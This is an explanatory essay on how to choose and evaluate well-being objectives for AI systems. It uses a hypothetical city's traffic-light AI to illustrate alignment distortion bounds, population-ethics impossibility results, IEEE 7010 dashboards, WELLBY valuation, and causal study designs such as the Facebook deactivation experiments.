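Suppose the council accepts average utility as its goal. An AI developer can rarely observe utilities and usually trains a system on people's choices between two options. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and chooses x over y with probability

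1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 5, someone who prefers x by a full point chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by a tenth of a point chooses it 62 per cent of the time. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

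If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, so at β = 5 the best guarantee is about 39 per cent of the achievable average.

The proof uses a population that Harnwick could resemble. Suppose 19.9 per cent of residents badly need a plan with long crossing times, and get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from any other plan. The rest get 0.1 from every other plan and 0 from this one. At β = 5, every comparison then splits evenly. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it shifts the probability of a choice only about four times as far, because someone who is nearly certain to choose an option can't become much more likely to choose it. The crossing plan gives an average utility of 0.199 and each of the others gives 0.080, but nothing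 in the data distinguishes them.

Gölz and colleagues then compare the main training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward score to everybody's choices, as if a single person had made them, and trains the model to earn a high reward. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. Developers normally also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. For large β, the bounds are roughly:

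| Method | Distortion with a free choice of options | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| NLHF | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

RLHF does so badly in the last column because one set of scores can't fit a divided population. The fitting procedure gets the frequently compared pairs right at the expense of the rare ones. If the model has to stay close to the original, it may have to choose between two responses that people rarely compared.

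These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. The result also assumes a common scale from 0 to 1, which requires the comparison between people that Arrow rejected. Still, it gives Harnwick a reason to ask residents how much a plan matters to them as well as which one they prefer. Collecting many linked comparisons from the same person would also help, since a statistician could use them to recover that person's utilities up to a constant.

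An average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the β/2 guarantee to every group on a list set in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated choice per person, their method had a distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method works by giving different people different responses, which a chatbot can do but Harnwick's traffic lights can't, because everyone at a junction faces the same red light.

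### When the population changes

The examples so far compare the same people before and after, but the mean also changes when people die or move. If the resident who scores 2 dies, the mean rises from 6.4 to 7.5, so a traffic system that killed unhappy pedestrians would appear to improve well-being. The mean can also fall when nobody is worse off. If a sixth resident arrives from a town where she scored 3 and now scores 6, she has gained three points, but the mean falls from 6.4 to 6.3.

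Using totals avoids both mistakes and is the natural choice for anyone who counts in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The death lowers the total from 32 to 30, and the arrival raises it to 38. But a total can rise merely because there are more people. Harnwick's 300,000 adults at an average of 7.1 produce 2.13 million WELLBYs a year, and 600,000 adults at 3.6 would produce 2.16 million. The comparison also depends on which score makes a life neutral, neither good nor bad for the person living it. If that score is 2 instead of 0, the smaller city has the higher total, 1.53 million to 0.96 million.

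For traffic lights, the council can avoid most of this by following everyone who lived in Harnwick on launch day, including those who move away, and counting the years that people lose by dying. The council still has to score the lost years, but arrivals and departures no longer change the figure. The method doesn't work for a system that affects how many people are born, such as one that allocates housing or fertility treatment, because some of the people affected would not otherwise exist.

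### Arrhenius's theorem and fixed AI objectives

Philosophers have looked for a better rule than the total or the average, and Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every candidate has some consequence that most people would reject. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists six such consequences, and any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of them. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any very happy population, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Another is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people with lives worth living.

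Eckersley also gives a simpler theorem by Arrhenius. Four populations can illustrate it, with well-being scored so that 0 is a neutral life and 100 is an excellent one.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Happy few | 1,000 people at 90 |
| Happy few plus others | 1,000 people at 100 and 99,000 at 1 |
| Equal crowd | 100,000 people at 2 |
| Slightly happier crowd | 100,000 people at 3 |

Each of these judgements seems reasonable:

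- **Dominance addition:** "happy few plus others" is at least as good as "happy few", because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living.
- **Inequality aversion:** "equal crowd" is at least as good as "happy few plus others", because it is perfectly equal and the total is slightly higher. (The condition requires this only for some sufficiently large number of extra people.)
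- **Egalitarian dominance:** "slightly happier crowd" is better than "equal crowd", because everyone is better off.
- **Quality:** "happy few" is at least as good as "slightly happier crowd", because no number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a thousand excellent ones.

Together, these conditions imply that the slightly happier crowd is better than itself, so we must reject at least one of them. Adding up well-being violates the quality condition, and averaging it violates dominance addition.

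Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Learning the function from human feedback would not help, because a learned function still puts outcomes in a complete order and the people giving feedback have the same conflicting intuitions. He prefers an objective that can leave some comparisons undecided or attach probabilities to them. At least two comparisons in the cycle have to be undecided. If only the comparison between the happy few and the slightly happier crowd were undecided, the other three would settle it in favour of the crowd. When a comparison is undecided, the system could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley admits none of his suggested strategies is ideal.

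The theorem is a weaker argument against Harnwick's traffic objective than against an AI system with wide powers, because the populations that a fixed function must rank badly may never be among the traffic system's options. Eckersley replies that bureaucracies already face the same tensions on a small scale, for example when a health service weighs length of life against quality of life. That is true of conflicting aims in general, but the theorem's problem cases involve changes such as adding 99,000 people, which retiming a bus lane will not do. The danger grows with the range of actions a system can search, since a powerful optimiser is more likely to find the extreme cases that a function ranks badly.

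### Do mental states offer a way out?

Aliman and Kester accept that the theorem is sound but believe that their framework escapes it. Their functions score a transition as a present person perceives it and don't rank populations by their members' welfare. For example, they compare population A, 10 billion people with very high welfare, with population Z, 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. People today would find a policy leading to Z repugnant, so the function gives that policy a low score. People already living in a population like Z might be just as horrified by a policy leading to A, because most of them would have to die out or be killed.

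These two reactions are consistent. Moving from today's world to Z and moving from a Z-like world to A are different transitions, so the same function can score both badly.

But the theorem applies again once the starting point is fixed. Suppose people alive today score four policies, each leading by equally peaceful means to one of the four populations in the table. Whatever feelings lie behind the scores, a ranking by number can't contain a cycle, so at least one of the four judgements must fail. Making utility depend on mental states lets present feelings decide which judgement fails, but it doesn't make the judgements compatible. If people compare the policies two at a time and their preferences do form a cycle, no function of this kind can reproduce those preferences.

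Aliman and Kester could reply that they only want to model what people feel today, and that they never claimed those feelings would satisfy a philosopher's conditions. This is consistent, but it gives a say only to people who already exist. Eckersley similarly worries that systems that learn by pooling the preferences of existing people could amount to a dictatorship of the present.

Even a successful escape would apply only to the objective. The later well-being check that Aliman and Kester propose needs a figure for the people alive at the time of the survey. The council would still have to decide whether that figure is a total or an average, and how to account for people who have died, moved in or been born since the launch.

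## Combining areas of life into one result

After Harnwick's council decides how much weight to give different people, it still has to decide how much weight to give different parts of their lives. Suppose the new lights cut the average journey from 27 minutes to 24, partly by sending lorries through residential streets at four in the morning, and the share of residents who say they sleep well falls from 60 per cent to 52. The transport department would report a success, but the health department would report a failure. The system's objective includes quiet streets, but it averages noise over the whole day, so a few lorries at night barely change its score.

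Any system built for one domain can do this, because its designers measure what they want to improve and have little reason to measure anything else. The council can include the other domains by listing them side by side on a dashboard, combining them into a weighted index, or converting every change into its effect on overall life satisfaction.

### IEEE 7010, a dashboard without a total

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes technical standards, published a method for assessing how AI affects human well-being in May 2020. IEEE (2020) calls it IEEE 7010-2020 and classes it as a recommended practice, which means that it describes what organisations should do but compels nobody. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe the method, which they helped to write. It has five activities:

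1. **Analysis and consultation.** The organisation writes down what the system does, what need it meets, who will use it, who else it could affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. It also interviews users and other affected people. In Harnwick, these would include people who live on the lorry routes and never drive.
2. **Choosing indicators.** The organisation builds a dashboard of indicators for the effects it has identified. It records where each indicator comes from, why it chose it, which domain it belongs to and any changes it made to it.
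3. **Collecting data.** It takes a baseline from users, from other affected people and from a statistically similar population. It then collects the same data repeatedly once the system is in use, on a timetable that it sets itself.
4. **Analysis and improvement.** It looks for changes since the baseline and differences from the comparison population, and uses them to improve the system.
5. **Repetition.** It goes through the process again with better indicators and data.

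The standard has twelve domains: satisfaction with life, affect, psychological well-being, health, work, education, economy, community, culture, government, environment and human settlements. An organisation starts with a domain and works towards something measurable. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of a developer who identifies the environment as a concern and then increased air pollution as a specific possible effect. Harnwick could similarly move from health to the share of residents who sleep well, provided someone mentions lorries in the interviews.

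The indicators come from established well-being surveys and indices, and organisations may adapt them, for instance when a national indicator is too coarse for one city. Laura Musikanski, who chaired the working group, calls the collection nearly encyclopedic in *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* (Musikanski, 2020). With so many to choose from, an organisation could pick the indicators most likely to make its product look good. It has to write down its reasons, which makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

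Schiff and colleagues give no rule for combining the indicators into one score. This keeps Harnwick's loss of sleep visible, because a gain in another row can't offset it. But the council can't tell from the dashboard whether the lights did more good than harm, and a press officer can quote whichever row looks best.

A long dashboard will also produce false alarms. Suppose each of twelve indicators has a 5 per cent chance of showing a decline when nothing has got worse. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The council would do better to treat a decline as a reason to collect more data on that domain. Demanding stronger evidence for each indicator would reduce false alarms but miss more real harms.

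### What has happened to IEEE 7010 since 2020

*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) proposes adding rows for common principles of AI ethics. An organisation might measure whether users know what data the system collects (privacy), how easily they can opt out of an automated decision (human control), and whether people feel discriminated against in their neighbourhood (fairness). The paper's example is an imaginary company whose AI assistant suggests games and reading for parents and children. The assistant could help children learn while reducing the time their parents spend with them, the same kind of conflict between domains as in Harnwick.

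Havrda and Rakova also want governments or non-profit bodies to run a shared monitoring system, because few companies have the expertise to measure so many effects. Companies would see the results first, in confidence. That might persuade more of them to take part, but it would also let them publish only the favourable results. The proposal makes trade-offs easier to see but doesn't say how to resolve them. Havrda and Rakova name the conflict between safety and privacy as a subject for later research.

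IEEE's follow-up work has mostly widened the subject. Its *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* addresses flourishing, which includes both well-being and the social, institutional and ecological conditions that sustain it. The initiative plans indicators, practical guides, pilot projects and proposals for extending the standard. In November 2021 IEEE also authorised a project on applying 7010 to companies' environmental and social goals, *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)*, which will refer to recognised indicators but set no metrics of its own. The 2020 text is still the active standard, and IEEE lists no current projects for the group that wrote it.

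Nobody appears to have published an application of IEEE 7010 with well-being data from before and after an AI system was introduced. Schiff and colleagues said in 2020 that no case studies existed yet, and the standard's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *IEEE 7010-2020*, lists no use cases. The catalogue depends on users to submit their experiences, and companies may have done assessments without publishing them. Still, after six years there is no public evidence that the method detects harms that an ordinary evaluation would miss.

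### How weights can reverse the verdict

A weighted index gives the council a single answer, which a dashboard doesn't. To build one, the council first has to put both domains on a common scale. Suppose it scores transport from 0, for an average journey of 40 minutes, to 100, for one of 15 minutes. Each minute saved is then worth 4 points, and the new lights raise the score from 52 to 64. For sleep, it uses the percentage of residents who sleep well, which falls from 60 to 52.

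| Weight on transport | Weight on sleep | Index before | Index after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | Better |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 56.8 | 56.8 | No change |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 57.6 | 55.6 | Worse |

If *w* is the weight on transport, the index changes by 12*w* − 8(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* is 0.4. Few people could say whether transport deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5, but residents can much more easily debate the trade-off a weight implies. In a city of 300,000 adults, equal weights imply that cutting the average journey by one minute makes up for 12,000 people no longer sleeping well. At the break-even weight of 0.4, it makes up for 8,000.

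The effect of each weight depends on the scale it is applied to. If the council had set the bottom of the transport scale at 65 minutes instead of 40, each minute would be worth only 2 points, and the same lights would raise the score by 6. With equal weights, the index would then fall by 1 point instead of rising by 2. A council that publishes its weights but not the ends of its scales has therefore not disclosed how it trades one domain against another.

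Some indices use a geometric mean so that a high score in one domain can't easily make up for a low score in another. Ruan and colleagues cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which rates chatbots' answers in seven areas and combines the ratings this way. A geometric mean wouldn't have revealed the decline in sleep in Harnwick. The mean of the two scores there rises from 55.9 to 57.7 even though sleep falls from 60 to 52, because the method penalises low scores and 52 is still in the middle of the scale.

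### Where the weights can come from

Experts can set the weights quickly, and they know things most residents don't, such as how broken sleep affects the heart. But medical knowledge can't establish how much health a city should give up for shorter journeys.

The council could ask residents about the trade-off directly, for instance how many people's lost sleep a minute off the average journey would justify. The UK government already uses such surveys to value health. However, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guidance on appraising spending, warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends these surveys only where good evidence from people's actual choices isn't available. In Harnwick, that evidence could come from comparing the prices of similar homes on quiet and noisy streets. But prices reflect what buyers can afford, and a buyer who views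 a house at noon may not know about the lorries.

A third source is a regression on life satisfaction, which estimates how satisfaction varies with each domain when the others stay fixed:

L = a + b₁T + b₂S + other factors

Here L is life satisfaction, T is the transport score and S is the sleep score. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the differences in life satisfaction associated with one more point on T and S respectively, and the council uses them as weights. HM Treasury calls the general approach wellbeing valuation and notes that it draws on people's experiences, not their predictions. This is an advantage over stated trade-offs, because residents may be wrong about how much the noise will bother them.

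But unhappy people also sleep badly, so part of b₂ may reflect the effect of unhappiness on sleep. The equation also assumes that a point of sleep matters equally to everyone. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes evidence against such simple sums. People who lose a job suffer less if they have support from friends and family, and people with low well-being gain more from time in green spaces. Therefore, a weight that is right on average could be wrong for the people who live on the lorry routes.

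### Double counting and correlated indicators

A domain can get extra weight in an index by accident. If the council adds hours of sleep and daytime tiredness to its list and weights all four indicators equally, sleep gets three quarters of the total weight. Aliman and Kester's clusters of correlated parameters guard against this.

Double counting is harder to spot when one domain affects another. Education improves people's lives partly by helping them get better jobs, so an index that includes both education and employment counts some of the same benefit twice. Adding up the twelve domains of IEEE 7010 would have this problem too, because satisfaction with life depends on health, work and community, which are separate domains.

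Correlation alone is a poor reason to delete an indicator. Income and health tend to go together, but most people would want to be healthier even if their income stayed the same. For any pair of indicators, the council can ask whether an improvement in one would still matter if the other didn't change.

Two measures can also be correlated across residents even when the system affects them differently. Perhaps the wealthier parts of Harnwick have always had both faster journeys and better sleep. A statistician might drop the sleep question because transport predicts it so well. If the new lights then speed up journeys but worsen sleep, the council will have dropped the only indicator that would have shown the harm.

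### Life satisfaction as a common currency

Instead of choosing weights, the council could estimate how much each change affects people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole, then add up the effects in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The figures below are invented examples of effects that research elsewhere might suggest.

| Change | People affected | Effect on each person's life satisfaction | WELLBYs in a year |
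|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter journeys | 200,000 | +0.015 | +3,000 |
| Loss of good sleep | 24,000 | −0.2 | −4,800 |
| Total | | | −1,800 |

The lights have done more harm than good. The calculation still uses weights, but they now come from evidence about life satisfaction. A point on the transport scale is worth 250 WELLBYs and a point on the sleep scale 600, which is equivalent to weighting transport at about 0.29 in the earlier index.

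To compare the result with costs in pounds, the council needs a price per WELLBY. The UK Treasury's central value is £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000 in 2019 prices, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. The loss of 1,800 WELLBYs therefore comes to £23.4 million a year, or between £18 million and £28.8 million. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end of the range is consistent with the value the government already placed on a year of life in good health, and the upper end comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Every point of life satisfaction has the same price, so moving someone from 2 to 3 counts as much as moving someone from 8 to 9.

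These figures come from 2021 guidance that is still current. The new Green Book, published in February 2026, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to that guidance for its value. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She cited the 2021 text and announced no new version (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

### What the WELLBY misses

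The council could hardly check this calculation with its own survey. A loss of 1,800 WELLBYs among 300,000 adults averages 0.006 points per adult, and the margin of error with 2,000 respondents per survey is about 0.12. Reducing the margin to 0.006 with a new sample each time would take more than 800,000 respondents per survey, well over twice the adult population. The council therefore has to rely on estimates from other places for a system with small effects. HM Treasury warns that such values may come from circumstances very different from those of the proposal.

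WELLBYs can also lead to double counting. The Green Book has a separate price for travel time, so a council that adds the value of the minutes saved to the WELLBYs from shorter journeys counts the same benefit twice. It should use only one of the two measures for each effect.

The sum leaves out other effects, such as carbon emissions from the extra lorry traffic. These will mostly harm people who live elsewhere or aren't yet born, and a survey of adults in Harnwick doesn't include them. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Summary of HM Treasury's Green Book valuation of wellbeing guidance for appraisal* lists environmental issues among the questions that the guidance leaves open, along with how to treat other measures of subjective well-being, such as feelings, and how to value the quality and length of life together. Ruan and colleagues object that a single life-satisfaction score makes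 it hard to see when one part of life is getting worse. In the table above, the loss of sleep is visible only because the council calculated it separately, so the council should publish the separate lines along with the total.

The Treasury doesn't rely on one figure alone to make decisions. According to the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition of the Green Book treats value for money as a balanced judgement that includes risks, effects without a price and the distribution of gains and losses. The UK's statisticians likewise report ten areas of national well-being side by side, and only one covers people's ratings of their own lives.

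### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues' 2026 proposal combines a dashboard with a weighted index, reporting each dimension of well-being as well as a total. They score physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, using survey answers together with records such as sickness absence and air quality. Spiritual well-being includes meaning and purpose and doesn't require religion. A weighted sum of the six scores gives total flourishing, F, and the return on flourishing is

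RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the resources invested.

As an index, the weighted sum has the problems described above. The six weights are supposed to reflect society's preferences, but Ruan and colleagues give no values for them and say nobody has calibrated them. Emotional well-being includes life satisfaction, which already depends on health, money and relationships, so the sum counts these more than once. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the six dimensions overlap but don't correct for it. Their formula also uses the same symbol for the weights on people and the weights on dimensions, and doesn't show how to apply both at once.

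Dividing by cost can also favour a small project over one that does much more good. Suppose Harnwick could hand out earplugs for £10,000 and raise F by 0.01, or reroute the lorries for £2 million and raise it by 1. The earplugs have twice the return per pound, although rerouting raises F a hundred times as much. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* says that decision-makers have relied too heavily on a similar ratio, of benefits to costs, and that the Treasury does not simply rank projects by it.

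The most useful part of the proposal is a set of conditions that a high return can't override. An organisation should normally expand a system only if the return is positive, no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights and assumptions, and no feasible alternative does better. In a hypothetical example, a company brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. This would count as a success in a normal business case, but under the proposed conditions the company would have to redesign the jobs and test again.

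Harnwick's lights would fail the fourth condition, because the verdict is different at weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Whether they fail the second and third depends on the council's choices. If the threshold for sleep is 50 per cent, a fall from 60 to 52 passes. The people on the lorry routes have suffered a serious loss, but they count as an affected group only if the council lists them. If it divides residents by age and income instead, every group may show a small decline that seems acceptable. Before the lights are changed, the council should therefore define some groups by where people live.

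## Separating an AI system's effect from other changes

Suppose Harnwick's council is confident that residents' life satisfaction really did fall by 0.1 points in the year after the launch. It still doesn't know what the new lights did, because

change in the average = effect of the system + change that would have happened anyway

A before-and-after comparison measures only the total change in well-being, so the closure of the city's largest employer, a factory, could be hiding a benefit from the lights. Surveying more people would measure the total more precisely, but wouldn't help the council separate the effect of the lights from the effects of other changes.

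Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid Americans to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Emotional state in the comparison groups worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) as the election approached. Quitting Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. A researcher who had surveyed only the quitters would probably have seen a slight decline and concluded that quitting didn't help.

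Medicine and economics have several study designs for separating an intervention's effect from other changes. In *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues (2020) suggested applying such designs to AI by treating a system as an intervention on the public.

### Randomised access

Suppose Harnwick also commissions an AI journey planner, a phone app that tells residents when to leave and which way to go. Twenty thousand people volunteer to try it. The council gives 10,000 of them access by lottery and asks the rest to wait a year. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average in income, health and temperament, and both live through the same factory closure. The council can then estimate the app's average effect by subtracting the waiting group's mean score from the winners' mean score.

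Some winners will never install the app. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the people who do install it may be better organised or happier to begin with. The council should compare the average score of all the winners with that of everyone who is waiting, then divide the gap by the difference in the share of each group that uses the app. If 60 per cent of winners use it, nobody in the waiting group does, and winners score 0.06 points higher on average, the average effect on those who use it is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 points. This assumes that winning the lottery changes people's scores only through the app.

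The result applies to people who volunteer for such studies. It is an average, so it only loosely limits how many individuals could have gained or lost.

### Randomised abstention and the Facebook experiments

When most people already use a system, researchers can't easily test its effect by giving new people access. They can instead pay a random selection of users to stop. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The well-being comparison included about 1,600 people. Those who quit spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They also reported higher well-being, including feeling less depressed by 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they used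 Facebook much less and put a lower value on it. This suggests that the amount people would pay to keep a product can overstate how much it benefits them.

The 2020 election study was about twenty times larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. The short break gave everyone the sense of being in a study of quitting, so the groups had less reason to answer differently to please the researchers or to drop out at different rates. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same design with ChatGPT.

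Allcott and colleagues asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks and combined the answers into an index. Quitting Facebook raised the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Quitting Instagram raised it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider project. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people moving up one answer, for instance from "sometimes" to "often" happy. Psychological interventions such as mindfulness training typically have an effect more than four times as large.

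These numbers may not apply more widely, partly because fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the experiment. Participants also switched to other apps. Quitting Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9, and people who quit Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with the other apps on people's phones, and the results could change if those apps did.

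The effect of quitting social media may also not be the opposite of the effect of joining it. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) gives the example of a girl who has used social media heavily for two years and formed a habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks off may do little to break that habit, even if three weeks of first use might be enough to start it. A longer break could bring larger benefits as the habit fades, or smaller ones as the novelty of the break wears off.

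### Staggered rollout and difference-in-differences

Harnwick can't hold a lottery for its traffic lights, because everyone at a junction faces the same ones. But it can compare itself with a city that kept its old lights. Suppose the average in neighbouring Aldmere, another invented city, fell from 7.3 to 7.0 over the same year. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(Harnwick after − Harnwick before) − (Aldmere after − Aldmere before)
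= (7.1 − 7.2) − (7.0 − 7.3) = +0.2

The calculation removes any fixed difference between the cities, such as Aldmere's better weather, and any change that affects both equally, such as a national recession. It depends on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the new lights, Harnwick's average would have changed by the same number of points as Aldmere's. The assumption fails if the closed factory employed people in Harnwick but not in Aldmere.

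Difference-in-differences assumes that average well-being in the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the AI system. Nobody can check this directly, but the council can look at whether the two averages moved together in the years before the launch. It should also prefer a comparison city that started at a similar level. Suppose 10 per cent of people are depressed in one city and 20 per cent in another, and a bad year raises both rates by a fifth, or 2 and 4 percentage points. If the second city happened to install an AI system that year, difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the extra 2 points to the system.

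When a system reaches many places at different times, evaluators can use all the launches together. The usual equation is

Yᵢ𝒸ₜ = α𝒸 + δₜ + β × Access𝒸ₜ + εᵢ𝒸ₜ

Here Y is the score of person i in community c at time t, α is the community's usual level, δ is the change common to all communities, and Access is 1 once the system has arrived and 0 before. The coefficient β is the estimated effect, and ε is everything else.

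This equation can give a wrong estimate if the effect grows over time. Suppose a system lowers well-being by 0.1 points in its first year and by another 0.1 in its second. An early city gets it in 2027 and a late city in 2028. From 2027 to 2028, well-being falls by 0.1 in both cities, in the late one because the system has just arrived and in the early one because the harm is still growing. If the calculation uses the early city as a comparison for the late one, the estimated effect is zero. Newer methods avoid this by comparing places that have just received the system only with places that don't have it yet.

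### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined its launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey, collected in 17 waves between 2000 and 2008. They sorted the colleges into four groups by the semester in which Facebook arrived.

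Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.065. That is roughly 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. The researchers calculate that it corresponds to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a starting level of 25 per cent. The newer methods showed harm growing with time since the launch, while the standard equation showed a fairly flat effect, as expected from the problem just described. But the newer methods could follow the effect for only two semesters after the launch semester, because after that no colleges without Facebook were left for comparison. A government that wants to measure the long-term effect of an AI system should therefore leave a long gap between introducing it in the first places and in the last.

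The weak point is that Facebook didn't choose colleges at random. It began with Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, pointed out that students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, and that this difference was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate drops to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts that students' mental health at such different institutions would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

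Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before the launches, although the margins of error were wide enough to hide some divergence. They replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group may understate the harm, because its students were at higher risk and had Facebook for longest. That could explain the smaller estimate, but as Eckles answered, a higher-risk group is also less likely to follow the same trend as the others. A better defence is the researchers' other comparison, between students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Longer exposure was again associated with worse mental health, and this comparison doesn't require Harvard and a community college to follow parallel trends.

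The experiments and the rollout study have different weaknesses but all point to modest harm, so the direction of the effect is fairly credible. Its size is much less certain, especially for today's platforms, since Facebook had no news feed in 2004.

### Following the same people

If a system spreads without a lottery or a staggered launch, a council may have only a panel in which some people start using it and others don't. It can then replace the community's usual level in the equation with each person's own:

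Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Useᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

The term αᵢ is an *individual fixed effect*, which accounts for everything about a person that stays the same over time, such as a cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high scores. The estimate then comes from comparing how people's scores change when they start or stop using the system with how other people's scores change over the same period.

Fixed effects can't remove the influence of things that change at the same time as use. Suppose a Harnwick nurse takes a stressful job across the city and downloads the journey planner to get there. Her life satisfaction falls because of the job, but the fall appears in the equation as an effect of the planner. The error can also go the other way, for example if people download the planner when they start going out with a new partner. A fall in well-being may also lead someone to use a system more.

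Hundreds of studies of social media compare people with one another or follow them over time. Allcott and colleagues applied both approaches to the data from their 2020 experiment, where random assignment had already given a more trustworthy answer. The estimates from these approaches were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A larger panel wouldn't have corrected the bias. Where nothing better is available, a panel is still useful for spotting possible harms, but a council shouldn't approve or reject an objective on that evidence alone.

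### Comparing two objectives

Even a perfect estimate of a system's effect would not show that its objective is a good one. Suppose life satisfaction in Harnwick averages 7.1 under the new lights and would have averaged 6.9 under the old ones. If the same software would have achieved 7.15 when told only to minimise journey times, the 0.2-point gain would come from having lights that respond to traffic, and the residents' weighted objective would have produced a slightly worse result than the simpler one.

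To test the objective, the council has to keep the system the same and change only what it maximises. This is easy with the journey planner. A random half of users get a version that follows the residents' weights, and the other half get one that looks for the fastest route. The versions can look identical, so users needn't know which they have. This avoids a weakness of the Facebook experiments, in which people knew whether they had quit. Adding a group with no planner would show whether either version is better than having no planner.

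A staggered rollout can isolate the effect of an AI system's objective if every community already has the system and communities receive a new objective at different times. Paying people to stop using the system can't, because it removes the software and the objective together. A panel study could also follow people through the change, but if everyone switches on the same day, it gives only a before-and-after comparison, which can't separate the new objective's effect from other changes at the time.

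The council could run the traffic lights on one objective in some districts and another in the rest, then swap them. Swapping every few weeks would work for measuring feelings during journeys, which respond within a day, but not for life satisfaction, which takes months to change and may still reflect the previous objective after a swap.

### How many people a survey needs

Suppose 20 per cent of Harnwick's adults use the journey planner, and it raises their life satisfaction by 0.1 points. If it has no effect on anyone else, the city's average rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. To detect a difference d between two independent surveys, the number of people needed in each is

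n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

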